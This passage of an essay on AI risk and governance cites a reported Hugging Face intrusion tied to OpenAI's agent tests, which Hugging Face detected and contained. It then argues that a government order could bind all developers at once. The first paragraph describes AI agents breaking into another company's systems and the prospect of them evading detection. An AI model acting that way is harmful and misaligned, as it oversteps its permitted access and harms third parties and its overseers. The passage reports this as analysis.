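The Hugging Face break-in gives some support to the optimists. According to Fortune, Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Nobody at OpenAI had to refuse anything. Hugging Face could stop the intrusion because it had its own defences and the agents were not yet good enough to get past them unnoticed.

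A government could do more than any of these people, because a single order can cover every company in its territory. If all five developers in the earlier example obeyed such an order, one decision would replace five. The chance of success would then be the chance that the government acts in time. Nobody can estimate that from the behaviour of officers who could only refuse to press their own button.
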